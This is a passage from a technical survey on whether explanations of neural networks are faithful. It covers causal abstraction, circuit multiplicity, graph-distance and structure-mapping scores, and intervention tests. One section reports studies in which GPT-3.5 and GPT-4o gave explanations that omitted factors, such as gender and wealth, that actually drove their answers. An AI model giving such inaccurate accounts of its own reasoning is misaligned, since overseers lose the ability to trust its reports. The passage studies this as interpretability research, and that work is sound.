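They also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences in which one of two people gives the other something. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and picks the recipient accordingly. With random weights, models of every size matched this algorithm perfectly under a non-linear map, even though they couldn't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but under the non-linear map it matched the algorithm nearly perfectly at every stage of training. Under linear maps, the match followed the model's actual performance much more closely.

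The untrained models don't meet the theorem's fifth condition, so these results go beyond what it covers. But one algorithm for the shape task, which first copies the first shape, scored only about 50% with every kind of map. The non-linear map could fit this algorithm with more than 99% accuracy when there were 1,000 training examples, but not when there were 1.28 million. The translation that the theorem guarantees was probably too complicated for the map to learn.

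### Many circuits for one small network

Non-linear maps are not the only thing that can make a match too easy to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem using only logic gates and networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

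Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits by deleting parts of the network and checking whether the remainder still computed XOR. They found 85 that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they listed every way to assign logic gates to its neurons so that the gates' values were consistent with the neurons' activations. This produced 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit. The researchers then worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched the algorithms' steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

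As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute more gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates, presumably because more of the network was in use.

The totals overstate how many different algorithms were found, since Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a different explanation. Their circuit test is also lenient, because a part of the network that can compute XOR alone may not determine the answer when the whole network is running. A stricter test would also check what the deleted parts do, and would presumably rule out many of the 85 circuits. But different algorithms passed the interchange test too, and that result is hard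 to attribute to how explanations were counted.

We don't know how far this applies to language models, where nobody can list all the possibilities. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and researchers have given rival descriptions of how real language models add numbers.

### Comparing models without interpreting them

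If one model has many valid interpretations, it may be easier to ask whether two models share an interpretation. Sun and Toneva (2026) call this interpretive equivalence in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other, and they test for equivalence without stating either interpretation.

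The test starts with two models and makes a variant of the first by altering components that don't contribute to the behaviour. The variant should still work the same way. The test then checks whether the first model's internal representations are closer to those of its variant or to those of the second model, and repeats this with the roles reversed. If the models share an interpretation, the variant should be closer only about half the time. After $n$ rounds with two comparisons each, the score is

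$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|,$$

where $s$ is the number of comparisons in which the variant was closer. With ten rounds, 10 out of 20 gives a score of 1, 14 gives 0.6, and 20 gives 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on six hand-written methods for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10, with 100 transformers for each method. Models that used the same method scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 within the group of four methods based on sorting, and 0.01 between that group and the two methods based on counting. On the task of naming the recipient, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies had also found that the two families use different circuits.

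Sun and Toneva also prove limits on the distance $d_{\text{interp}}$ between two interpretations. With some of the terms combined, they are

$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}} - r}{L + 1} \;\le\; d_{\text{interp}} \;\le\; \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + 2\omega + d_{\text{repr}} + r.$$

Here $d_{\text{repr}}$ measures how badly linear maps convert one model's representations into the other's. $r$ covers differences between the models' outputs and any failure of the representations to relate linearly to those outputs. $L$ limits how much a small change in the circuit can change the representations. $\omega$ is the error in recovering the relevant parts of the circuit from the representations. $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how much two implementations of the same interpretation can differ.

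Suppose that $d_{\text{repr}}$ is 0.5, $r$ is 0.2, $L$ is 1, $\omega$ is 0.05 and each $\kappa$ is 0.1. The distance then lies between 0.15 and 1.0. If each $\kappa$ is 5, the upper limit rises to 10.8, which barely constrains the distance. Allowing every possible translation loosens the limit in this way, because it makes the set of models that count as implementing an interpretation as large as possible. The guarantee therefore needs a restricted set of translations just as much as causal abstraction does.

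Using the test also requires knowing which components can safely change. For the language models, Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that other researchers had found, so their results depend on those circuits being right. The test can't show directly whether an explanation is true, because it doesn't include one. In principle, someone could build a small model that works as the explanation describes and compare it with the original, though building one would be hard for most explanations.

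### Restricting the map and testing it

The most common response is to allow only linear maps. Experiments with known answers support this, since linear maps favoured the method each network had been trained to use. Geiger, Harding and Icard also knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. However, Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they may learn part of the task.

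A preference for simple maps is a less rigid version of the same idea. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a forum post, shows why simplicity matters. We can match the steps of any computation to successive whole numbers, but the numbers don't compute anything, because the mapping just lists the steps. The Pythia results fit this view, because simpler maps became sufficient as the largest model learned the task. However, it is hard to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Researchers who trained probes to read information from activations faced the same trade-off and never settled it. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues found that this preference could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they reasonably ask why one extra node should disqualify a completely different account.

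Testing on new inputs seems the most promising response, but unseen sentences aren't enough if they use familiar names. The untrained Pythia models passed that test. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a match for the untrained model, while the trained model still matched perfectly under a non-linear map. This is good evidence that new names can reveal when a map has memorised its training data. It doesn't show that new names can distinguish between two rival algorithms in a trained model, which is the harder problem for anyone checking an explanation.

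The network that compares a number with 3 shows why the choice of inputs matters even for linear maps. With only the inputs 1 and 5, the explanation in which the comparison has no effect can pass with a 60-degree rotation. Swapping the rotated coordinate moves the first neuron a quarter of the way towards its value on the other input, for example from −2 to −1, and the answer stays "no". But swapping from input 9 into input 2 moves the neuron from −1 to 0.75, so the answer changes to "yes" and the explanation fails. If we don't rotate the activations and instead swap the first neuron itself, the explanation in which the comparison decides the answer passes for every pair of numbers.

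### One-to-one matching and the choice of nodes

The one-to-one constraint from structure-mapping theory doesn't remove the unwanted matches. In Sutter and colleagues' proof, each step of the algorithm corresponds to exactly one translated variable, and the variables come in the right order. Méloux and colleagues assigned each gate to a single neuron and still found hundreds of interpretations per circuit. Allowing groups of neurons would have added more.

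Systematicity does slightly better. In the example with the number 3, it would favour the explanation in which the comparison contributes to the answer over the one in which the comparison has no effect. That happens to be correct, but it would favour the same explanation for a network in which the comparison really had no effect. It also does little to narrow down the XOR interpretations, because each of them forms a complete route from the inputs to the answer.

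Both rules take the nodes as given, but the freedom to find a match comes from choosing the nodes. Forbus and colleagues addressed the same weakness in the structure-mapping engine by using descriptions that someone or something else had produced. For a language model, the equivalent would be to fix the nodes before anyone reads the explanation. The features in an attribution graph partly meet this standard, because researchers train the replacement model without reference to any particular explanation. But they then group the features into supernodes by hand, perhaps with an explanation already in mind. CIE-Scorer is further from the standard, because it uses the explanation's sentences to decide what the internal nodes are.

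## What standard graph distances reward, on one small example

Once we have fixed the nodes of both graphs, we can use one of several standard measures to compare the explanation graph with the internal graph and get a single number. Researchers developed these measures mostly for things like molecules and social networks, so a good score may have little to do with faithfulness. We can test this by scoring explanations we already know to be true or false.

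The small network that answers "yes" if x or y exceeds 3 is convenient for this. Its internal graph needs only three nodes: the test of x (A), the test of y (B) and the answer (D), with arrows from A and B to D. The inputs and the unused component C are left out to keep the arithmetic short. Here are six explanations of it:

| Explanation | Wording | Arrows | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "Yes if x exceeds 3 or y exceeds 3" | A→D, B→D | Yes |
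| B omitted | "If x exceeds 3, the answer is yes" | A→D | Yes, but incomplete |
| A and B merged | "If there is a number above 3 among x and y, the answer is yes" | M→D | Yes, but less detailed |
| Invented step | "Yes if x, y or z exceeds 3" | A→D, B→D, C→D | No |
| "And" for "or" | "Yes if x and y both exceed 3" | A→D, B→D | No |
| Roles swapped | "The answer and the test of y decide the test of x" | D→A, B→A | No |

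The last explanation puts the answer before one of the tests that produced it. In all six explanations, each step has the same label as the component it describes, except the merged step, which is labelled M because no single component does what it describes.

### Counting overlaps and edits

The simplest measures count what the two graphs share. If $E$ is the set of nodes in the explanation and $I$ the set in the internal graph, then

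$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap I|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap I|}{|I|}, \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{|E \cap I|}{|E \cup I|}.$$

The same formulas work for arrows. The explanation that omits B has one arrow, which is correct, so its arrow precision is 1, its recall is 1/2 and its Jaccard score is 1/2. The explanation with the invented step has three arrows, two of them correct, so its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1 and its Jaccard score is 2/3.

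Graph edit distance is the cost of the cheapest series of changes that turns one graph into the other:

$$\mathrm{GED}(G_1, G_2) = \min_{e_1, \dots, e_k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} c(e_i),$$

where each $e_i$ adds, deletes or relabels something and $c$ is its cost. If every change costs 1, restoring B takes two changes, one for the node and one for its arrow. Removing the invented step also takes two. The merged explanation needs three: relabel M as A, add B, and add B's arrow. Shivottam and Mishra (2026), in *Towards Metric-Faithful Neural Graph Matching*, note that exact computation quickly becomes impractical as graphs grow, which is why many programs only estimate the distance.

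A third approach looks for the maximum common subgraph, the largest graph that occurs inside both. One way to turn its size into a distance is

$$d_{\mathrm{MCS}} = 1 - \frac{|\mathrm{MCS}(G_1, G_2)|}{\max(|V_1|, |V_2|)},$$

where $|V_1|$ and $|V_2|$ are the numbers of nodes and the vertical bars around MCS count its nodes. In the results below, this measure ignores labels. The explanation with the invented step then contains the whole three-node graph, so its distance is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. The explanation that omits B shares only two nodes with the network, so its distance is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33.

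### Soft matching

Optimal transport allows a looser match. *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport* (Seyedi, Candelieri and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Gaspard Monge's problem of moving piles of earth into holes with the least effort. Monge sent each pile to one place, but in 1942 Leonid Kantorovich allowed a pile to be split.

For graphs, the earth is weight placed on the nodes. A soft coupling $\pi$ states how much weight $\pi_{ij}$ goes from node $i$ of one graph to node $j$ of the other, and all the weight on both sides has to be used. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance then compares connections. With squared differences, and without taking the final root, it is

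$$\mathrm{GW} = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \big(C_1(i,k) - C_2(j,l)\big)^2 \, \pi_{ij}\, \pi_{kl},$$

where $C_1(i,k)$ is 1 if the first graph has an arrow from $i$ to $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $C_2$ does the same for the second graph. Many versions assume that connections have no direction, but Chowdhury and Mémoli (2018), in *The Gromov-Wasserstein distance between networks and stable network invariants*, extended the distance to directed networks.

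The fused version also compares the nodes themselves. Vayer, Chapel and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Transport for structured data with application on graphs*, define it, again with squared differences, as

$$\mathrm{FGW}_\alpha = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \Big[(1-\alpha)\, d(a_i, b_j)^2 + \alpha \big(C_1(i,k) - C_2(j,l)\big)^2\Big] \pi_{ij}\, \pi_{kl},$$

where $d(a_i, b_j)$ is the difference between the features of two nodes. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance. At 0 only the features count, and at 1 only the connections do. For the small network, let $d$ be 0 for nodes with the same label and 1 otherwise, set $\alpha$ to 0.5, and give all nodes in a graph equal weight, as *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* does with the sentences it compares.

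For the explanation that omits B, the cheapest coupling is:

| | Network's A (1/3) | Network's B (1/3) | Network's D (1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation's A (1/2) | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Explanation's D (1/2) | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

B's weight has to come from somewhere, so half of it comes from the test of x and half from the answer. Nobody would call the answer a partial match for the test of y, but the rule that all weight must be used forces one. (A variant called partial Gromov-Wasserstein drops this rule and matches only a fraction of the weight.)

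Since every entry of $C_1$ and $C_2$ is 0 or 1, the structural term is the total weight of the arrows in both graphs, minus twice the weight of their overlap. The explanation's arrow has weight 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the network's two arrows have weight 1/9 each. The overlap has weight 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, so the structural term is 1/4 + 2/9 − 1/3 = 5/36, or 0.139. A third of the weight pairs nodes with different labels, so the fused distance is 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 5/36 = 0.236.

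The same method gives a structural cost of 3/16 + 2/9 − 1/3 = 0.076 for the invented step. A quarter of the weight is on pairs with different labels, so the fused distance is 0.163.

### A structure-mapping score

For the comparison with structure-mapping theory, each explanation has to become a set of statements. This encoding treats "or" as two separate causes, each sufficient for a "yes", and leaves out what happens when the answer is "no":

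```
Network and exact explanation
  CAUSE(EXCEEDS(x, 3), ANSWER(yes))
  CAUSE(EXCEEDS(y, 3), ANSWER(yes))

B omitted
  CAUSE(EXCEEDS(x, 3), ANSWER(yes))

A and B merged   (n is "a number among x and y")
  CAUSE(EXCEEDS(n, 3), ANSWER(yes))

Invented step
  CAUSE(EXCEEDS(x, 3), ANSWER(yes))
  CAUSE(EXCEEDS(y, 3), ANSWER(yes))
  CAUSE(EXCEEDS(z, 3), ANSWER(yes))

"And" for "or"
  CAUSE(AND(EXCEEDS(x, 3), EXCEEDS(y, 3)), ANSWER(yes))

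Roles swapped
  CAUSE(ANSWER(yes), EXCEEDS(x, 3))
  CAUSE(EXCEEDS(y, 3), EXCEEDS(x, 3))
```

The scoring rule comes from *Structural Evaluation of Analogies* (Forbus and Gentner, 1989), which supplied the sensitivity analysis that the engine's first scoring rule lacked. Forbus and Gentner wanted a rule that rated analogies above surface matches, as people do, even when the descriptions contain far more facts about appearance than about causes. The original way of combining evidence failed at this, but a simpler rule that adds up the evidence for each match and caps the total at 1 worked.

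In this rule, a match between two statements with the same predicate starts with a small score. It passes that score, multiplied by a factor called Trickle-Down, to the matches between its arguments. Every setting that Forbus and Gentner sampled with starting scores from 0.001 to 0.01 and factors from 4 to 16 reproduced the human preference. The calculation here uses a starting score of 0.01 and a factor of 4, and counts only support from matches in the same interpretation.

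For the exact explanation, both CAUSE statements match and score 0.01 each. Each EXCEEDS statement gets 0.01 of its own and 0.04 from its CAUSE, for a total of 0.05. ANSWER gets 0.01 of its own and 0.04 from each of the two CAUSE statements above it, for a total of 0.09. Each object gets four times the combined score of the statements that contain it. That gives 0.20 each for x and y, 0.40 for the number 3, and 0.36 for "yes". The scores of all the statements and objects add up to 1.37.

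If the explanation uses "and", neither CAUSE can match, because AND and EXCEEDS are different predicates. The two EXCEEDS statements and ANSWER still match as isolated facts, but the total is only 0.23.

### What the scores show

The last column shows each structure-mapping score divided by the score the explanation would get if matched with itself. Higher values are better in the Jaccard and structure-mapping columns, and lower values are better in the others.

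| Explanation | Node Jaccard | Arrow Jaccard | Edit distance | Common-subgraph distance | GW | Fused GW | Structure-mapping score | Share of own maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.37 | 1 |
| B omitted | 0.67 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.139 | 0.236 | 0.71 | 1 |
| A and B merged | 0.25 | 0 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.139 | 0.403 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Invented step | 0.75 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.076 | 0.163 | 1.37 | 0.67 |
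| "And" for "or" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Roles swapped | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

Under the fused distance, all three false explanations are closer to the network than either of the true but imperfect ones. The edit distance ranks the merged explanation last, although that explanation gives the right answer on every input.

The "and" explanation gets a perfect score on all six graph measures because its graph is identical to the network's. Adding the gate type to D's label would help by raising the fused distance for "and" from 0 to 0.167, about the same as for the invented step. But someone has to know that the gate matters and add it, and a graph extracted from prose may show only that one step depends on two others.

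Measures that ignore labels can't detect swapped roles or a reversed chain. Suppose a model uses the squares of a triangle's legs to find the third side, then uses the third side to find the perimeter. An explanation in which the perimeter gives the third side and the third side gives the squares has every dependence backwards. But both graphs are chains of three nodes, and relabelling the ends turns one into the other, so the Gromov-Wasserstein distance between them is zero. The distance ignores labels by design. Rioux, Marks and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Gromov–Wasserstein Duality*, value its ability to recognise the same structure in two datasets that have no labels in common, but this property is poorly suited to testing whether an explanation has its causes in the right order.

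The fused distance can detect the swap only if $\alpha$ is low enough. Matching each node to the one with the same label gives $\tfrac{4}{9}\alpha$, because all four arrows are out of place. Matching the explanation's answer to A, and its test of x to D, lines up the arrows but gives $\tfrac{2}{3}(1-\alpha)$ for the wrong labels. Above $\alpha = 0.6$ the wrong match gives the smaller value, and at 0.9 the distance is only 0.067.

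Merging is harder to judge because the distance depends on details that have little to do with whether the explanation is true. Chowdhury and Mémoli treat nodes with identical incoming and outgoing connections as interchangeable, so merging them loses no information. A and B meet this condition, and if M had weight 2/3 and D had weight 1/3, the merged explanation's structural distance would fall to zero. *Learning to Predict Graphs with Fused Gromov-Wasserstein Barycenters* (2022) similarly describes the number of nodes as a graph's resolution. But the explanation that omits B has the same shape, so the same weights would also reduce its structural distance to zero.

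The features matter as much as the weights. If a text encoder placed M at a distance of 0.5 from both tests instead of 1, the merged explanation's fused distance would fall from 0.403 to 0.215. With the unequal weights as well, it would fall to 0.083, the lowest nonzero distance among the imperfect explanations. So the fused distance can score merging sensibly, but we knew which settings to choose only because we knew the right answer.

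The six graph measures also don't distinguish omissions from inventions. They are symmetric, so swapping the explanation and the network would not change the result. Omitting B and inventing a role for C give the same edit distance. On the other five measures, the invention scores better, but only because one extra part is a smaller share of a larger graph. An omission lowers only recall and an invention lowers only precision, so for faithfulness it seems better to report precision and recall separately than to combine them in a Jaccard score.

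### Overlap between real circuits

Interpretability researchers faced a related problem when comparing circuits, the parts of a model that carry out particular tasks. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) tested whether overlap between two circuits shows that they behave alike. They used GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 32,491 connections between components at the level of detail they studied.

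For each of nine tasks, they took the smallest circuit they had found that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance when they corrupted everything outside it. (They call such a circuit faithful, which means something different when applied to explanations.) They then calculated the Jaccard scores for each pair of circuits and ran each circuit on the other's task.

The overlap between two circuits correlated with their performance on each other's tasks, at 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for connections. This was partly to be expected, because circuits with almost nothing in common were bound to fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones were bound to succeed. Performance was less predictable in the middle of the range. For example, the circuit for completing prompts like "Tirana, the capital of" and the circuit for naming the category in prompts like "diamonds, and other" had a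 node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit recovered 0.61 of the performance on capitals, but the capitals circuit recovered only 0.2 on categories. The circuits for two number tasks had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each worked well on the other's task.

No symmetric score could have predicted both 0.61 and 0.2. The category circuit was much larger, so it presumably contained more of what the capitals task needed than the capitals circuit did of what the category task needed. Which parts overlap also matters. In the subject-verb agreement tests, a fast circuit-finding method kept producing circuits that didn't work at all, partly because it missed an essential connection from the input to the first MLP.

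Hanna and colleagues suggest a weighted edit distance, in which important connections count for more, and ask researchers to publish the importance of each connection. This would be an improvement for circuits, but for explanations the weights would also have to reflect how important each step is according to the explanation. Otherwise, deleting the invented arrow from C would add nothing to the distance, because C has no effect on the small network's answer.

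### Relations between relations

The small example has no long chains, so testing whether a measure gives connected claims a higher score requires the earlier example with two routes. Each explanation there got four of the six links right, but only one had both errors on the same route, which left its other route complete. If the wrong links are arrows that the model lacks, both explanations still have an arrow Jaccard score of 4/8.

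A more sophisticated distance might distinguish the different shapes, but it still couldn't express systematicity, the preference for systems bound by higher-order relations. In a flat graph, arrows can connect only nodes, not other arrows. An arrow can represent "A influences D", but "A's influence on D is enough without B's" is a claim about arrows, so the graph can include it only in a label.

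Writing the steps as statements joined by CAUSE partly solves this, because a match between two CAUSE statements also supports the matches beneath it. The explanation that omits B therefore scores 0.71, while the one that uses "and" scores 0.23 despite getting more isolated facts right. Gentner and Forbus (2025) likewise write that the engine favours deeper matches over shallower ones, even if both contain the same number of statements.

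But CAUSE alone doesn't reward a complete route. If each of the seven steps in the two-route example has a statement such as ACTIVE(a), and each step must match itself, both explanations score 1.99. Trickle-Down passes credit only from a statement to its arguments, so two links in a chain don't support each other just because they share a step.

Rewarding the complete route requires adding a relation above the links, for example ROUTE(CAUSE(a, b), CAUSE(b, c), CAUSE(c, answer)), which matches only if all three links do. The explanation with one complete route then scores 5.64, if its one correct link on the other route is the first, while the other explanation still scores 1.99. The encoding therefore makes systematicity possible, but the almost threefold advantage of having the errors on one route comes from a choice about how to write the description, not from anything in the model's computation.

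### Coherent stories that are false

Structure-mapping scores also have serious problems. In the table, the explanation with the invented step scores as high as the exact one because the engine rewards matches without penalizing anything that doesn't match. Dividing by the explanation's own maximum fixes this and ranks all three true explanations above all three false ones. Forbus and colleagues describe an earlier program for geometric puzzles that combined the engine's score with a penalty for extra items and a correction for size. However, dividing by the maximum also removes any penalty for omission, so an explanation that mentions one minor cause out of fifty would get full marks.

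The ranking also depends on how we encode "or". We could also reasonably describe the network with a single statement, CAUSE(OR(EXCEEDS(x, 3), EXCEEDS(y, 3)), ANSWER(yes)). The explanation that omits B then has no matching cause, because EXCEEDS can't match OR. Its score falls from 0.71 to 0.14, below the false explanation with "and", which stays at 0.23.

The most worrying failure comes from the engine ignoring object names. "Yes if y exceeds 3 or z exceeds 3" is false, but it scores 1.37, the same as the exact explanation, because the engine can match y and z with x and y. The reversed chain would also get the full score if all its steps used the same predicate. The table's swapped explanation scored lower only because a test and an answer have different predicates.

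Longer stories make this worse. If every step has the form ACTIVE(something), a matching chain of $k$ causal links scores $0.46k + 0.05$, as long as no match reaches the cap. Suppose a model's computation is a chain of five links. An explanation that correctly reports two of them scores 0.97, while a five-link story with every concept wrong scores 2.35 because it has the right shape. Dividing by the maximum doesn't help, since both would get 1.

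If we required certain correspondences, so that x matches only x, the five-link story would score zero. But the true merged explanation would also fall from 0.71 to 0.05, because n, the merged step's "number among x and y", could no longer match either x or y. For a language model, we would also need to know in advance which features represent which concepts.

A candidate inference is more useful here than the score. From the invented explanation, the engine infers that CAUSE(EXCEEDS(z, 3), ANSWER(yes)) also holds in the network. On the input (1, 2, 7), the explanation implies "yes", but the network answers "no".

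## Intervention experiments on the factors and steps an explanation states

In the small network, one well-chosen input was enough to refute the claim that z matters. Testing a language model's explanation this way takes more work, because researchers have to find the claims in its prose, then change one thing in the model or its input while keeping everything else the same. Most such experiments test only one part of the correspondence, such as whether the stated factors affect the answer or whether one written step affects the next.

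### Factors in the question

In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, personality and skills, but never gender.

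To measure this kind of mismatch, they calculate two numbers for each concept in a question. The first is the concept's causal effect, which is how much the model's answers change when the concept changes:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\big\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big),$$

where $P(Y \mid x)$ gives the probability of each answer to question $x$, $x_{c \to c'}$ is the question with the concept's value changed from $c$ to $c'$, and $n$ is the number of alternative values. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. For the swap of genders in the nursing question, it is about 0.42. The second number is how often the model's explanations present the concept as an influence, which for gender is zero. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across all the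 concepts in the question.

Matton and colleagues applied this to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, rewrote the questions and judged which concepts the explanations cited. Each model answered each version 50 times. Since most questions have only a few concepts, the researchers used a statistical model to pool information across questions. GPT-3.5 scored highest on both sets, with 0.75 on social bias and 0.50 on medicine. GPT-4o scored 0.56 and 0.34, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.62 and 0.30. But the 90% intervals overlap heavily (on social bias, 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so the scores are weak evidence about which model's explanations are more faithful.

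The results for individual questions are more informative. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The task is to say which of them is generally incompetent.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect / cited | GPT-4o: effect / cited | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect / cited |
|---|---|---|---|
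| What each man was doing | 0.37 / 100% | 0.03 / 100% | 0.03 / 55% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 / 2% | 0.03 / 0% | 0.03 / 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 / 2% | 0.64 / 0% | 0.03 / 10% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

All three models nearly always answered that the question could not be determined, and the two GPT models explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who asked for help. The mention of wealth was therefore part of the reason they had not chosen, presumably because of safety training, but their explanations left it out.

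The table also shows that the score can be less trustworthy than the numbers used to calculate it. GPT-3.5 scores 0.72 although its explanations almost never mention the concept with the second-largest effect. For Claude, all three effects round to 0.03, so a correlation can't be calculated from the rounded values. Its score of 0.45 must come from differences too small to appear in the table and from the statistical model's use of data from other questions.

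This design can find factors that an explanation cites but that have little effect, and factors that have a large effect but that it omits, whether one calls the explanation unfaithful or only incomplete. In one medical question, Claude's explanations never mentioned the patient's mental status on arrival, which had the largest effect of any concept (0.32), but always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

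Matton and colleagues change one concept at a time, which can miss causes when either of two would be enough on its own, as with the small network's answer to (5, 6, 7). They acknowledge that the method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several at once. The method also uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it can't show whether anything inside the model corresponds to a stated factor.

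### Concepts inside the model

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) searches the model's activations for the concepts an explanation states. It scores the explanation by the share of those concepts that pass a test inside the model, with a different test for each of two kinds of task.

The first kind is the two-hop question, which requires an intermediate fact. To complete "The country of origin of the movie maker that directed the movie Persona is", a model can first work out that the director was Ingmar Bergman, then recall that Bergman was Swedish. After the model answers and explains its answer, another model extracts the intermediate object named in the explanation. Bhan and colleagues then use a tool to describe the first model's hidden states in words, and check whether the same name appears in the description of any state where earlier research found such intermediate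 objects.

The experiment used Mistral 7B and three sizes of Gemma 2. Gemma-2-27B answered only 22% of the questions correctly. When it was right, its explanation named the correct intermediate object 78% of the time, but the tool found the correct object in the model's hidden states 65% of the time. The tool found the object that the explanation named, correct or not, in 69% of cases. For Mistral, it found the named object in 51% of cases when the answer was right and 33% when it was wrong.

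A missing name may mean that the model took a shortcut from the film to the country, as Bhan and colleagues suggest, but the tool may also have failed to read a name that was there. Finding the name is also inconclusive, because a model can represent Bergman without using that representation to answer. An interchange intervention would be a better test. If the explanation is correct, replacing the model's representation of Bergman with one of Fellini, taken from a question about another film, should change the answer to Italy.

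The second test does intervene. For tasks in which the model sorts news articles or legal clauses into categories, Bhan and colleagues find a direction in the activations for each concept by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. They then remove the concept gradually,

$$h \leftarrow h - \lambda\, v_c, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and $v_c$ the direction, and fit a straight line to the probability of the original answer. A concept counts as important if the line has a significant slope. (The published formula counts only positive slopes, which would mean that removing the concept made the answer more likely, so the sign is presumably reversed in practice.)

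| Model | News articles | Legal clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 55% | 59% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96% | 56% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 74% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 87% | 95% |

These are the average scores of explanations for correct answers. Neither column rises steadily with the size of the Gemma model, and a model that scores well on one task may not score well on the other. The concepts come from a fixed list, and Bhan and colleagues kept only cases where a linear probe could detect them. These restrictions leave less freedom in how activations are translated into concepts, which is reassuring because flexible maps easily produce matches. They may also make the explanations look better or worse than a wider sample would.

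The score is a kind of precision, so it doesn't account for concepts the explanation omits. It also tests each concept separately, so if an explanation says that an article is about business because it mentions a merger, both concepts could pass even if neither depended on the other.

### Influence between written steps

Dependences between steps need a different experiment. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, present a method called AttriCoT, which divides a question, a chain of thought and an answer into units such as sentences. It removes one unit at a time and measures how probable the model now finds each later unit. It then fits a linear model to the results,

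$$S_t = \gamma_t + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, I_\tau,$$

where $S_t$ is the average log probability of the words in unit $t$, $I_\tau$ is 1 if the earlier unit $\tau$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and $\gamma_t$ is a constant. The coefficient $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the estimated influence of unit $\tau$ on unit $t$. With single removals and no regularisation, it is just the drop in log probability. For example, if a step averages −0.2 per word normally and −0.9 without an earlier step, the earlier step's influence on it is 0.7. The full set of coefficients is a graph of how the written steps affect each other.

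Wei and colleagues tested the method on chains from four open reasoning models, using five sets of questions on mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic. For each unit, they removed up to a fifth of the earlier units, starting with those a method ranked highest, and measured how far the unit's log probability fell. They plotted this fall against the share of units removed, and a larger area under the curve means a better ranking. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the method scored 231 for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, and the closest earlier method scored 196.

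Wei and colleagues also asked each model to rank the earlier units itself. The same Llama model scored 107 at best, and Qwen3-8B scored 67, compared with 167 for AttriCoT. This is a small test of self-explanation, since the models had to report which of their steps had mattered for a later one, and they did it badly. However, the comparison favours AttriCoT, which computes its scores from the same kind of removal that the evaluation uses. It might be more useful to compare AttriCoT's coefficients with the dependences stated in each chain. Wei and colleagues don't do this, but someone could by drawing an explanation graph for each chain.

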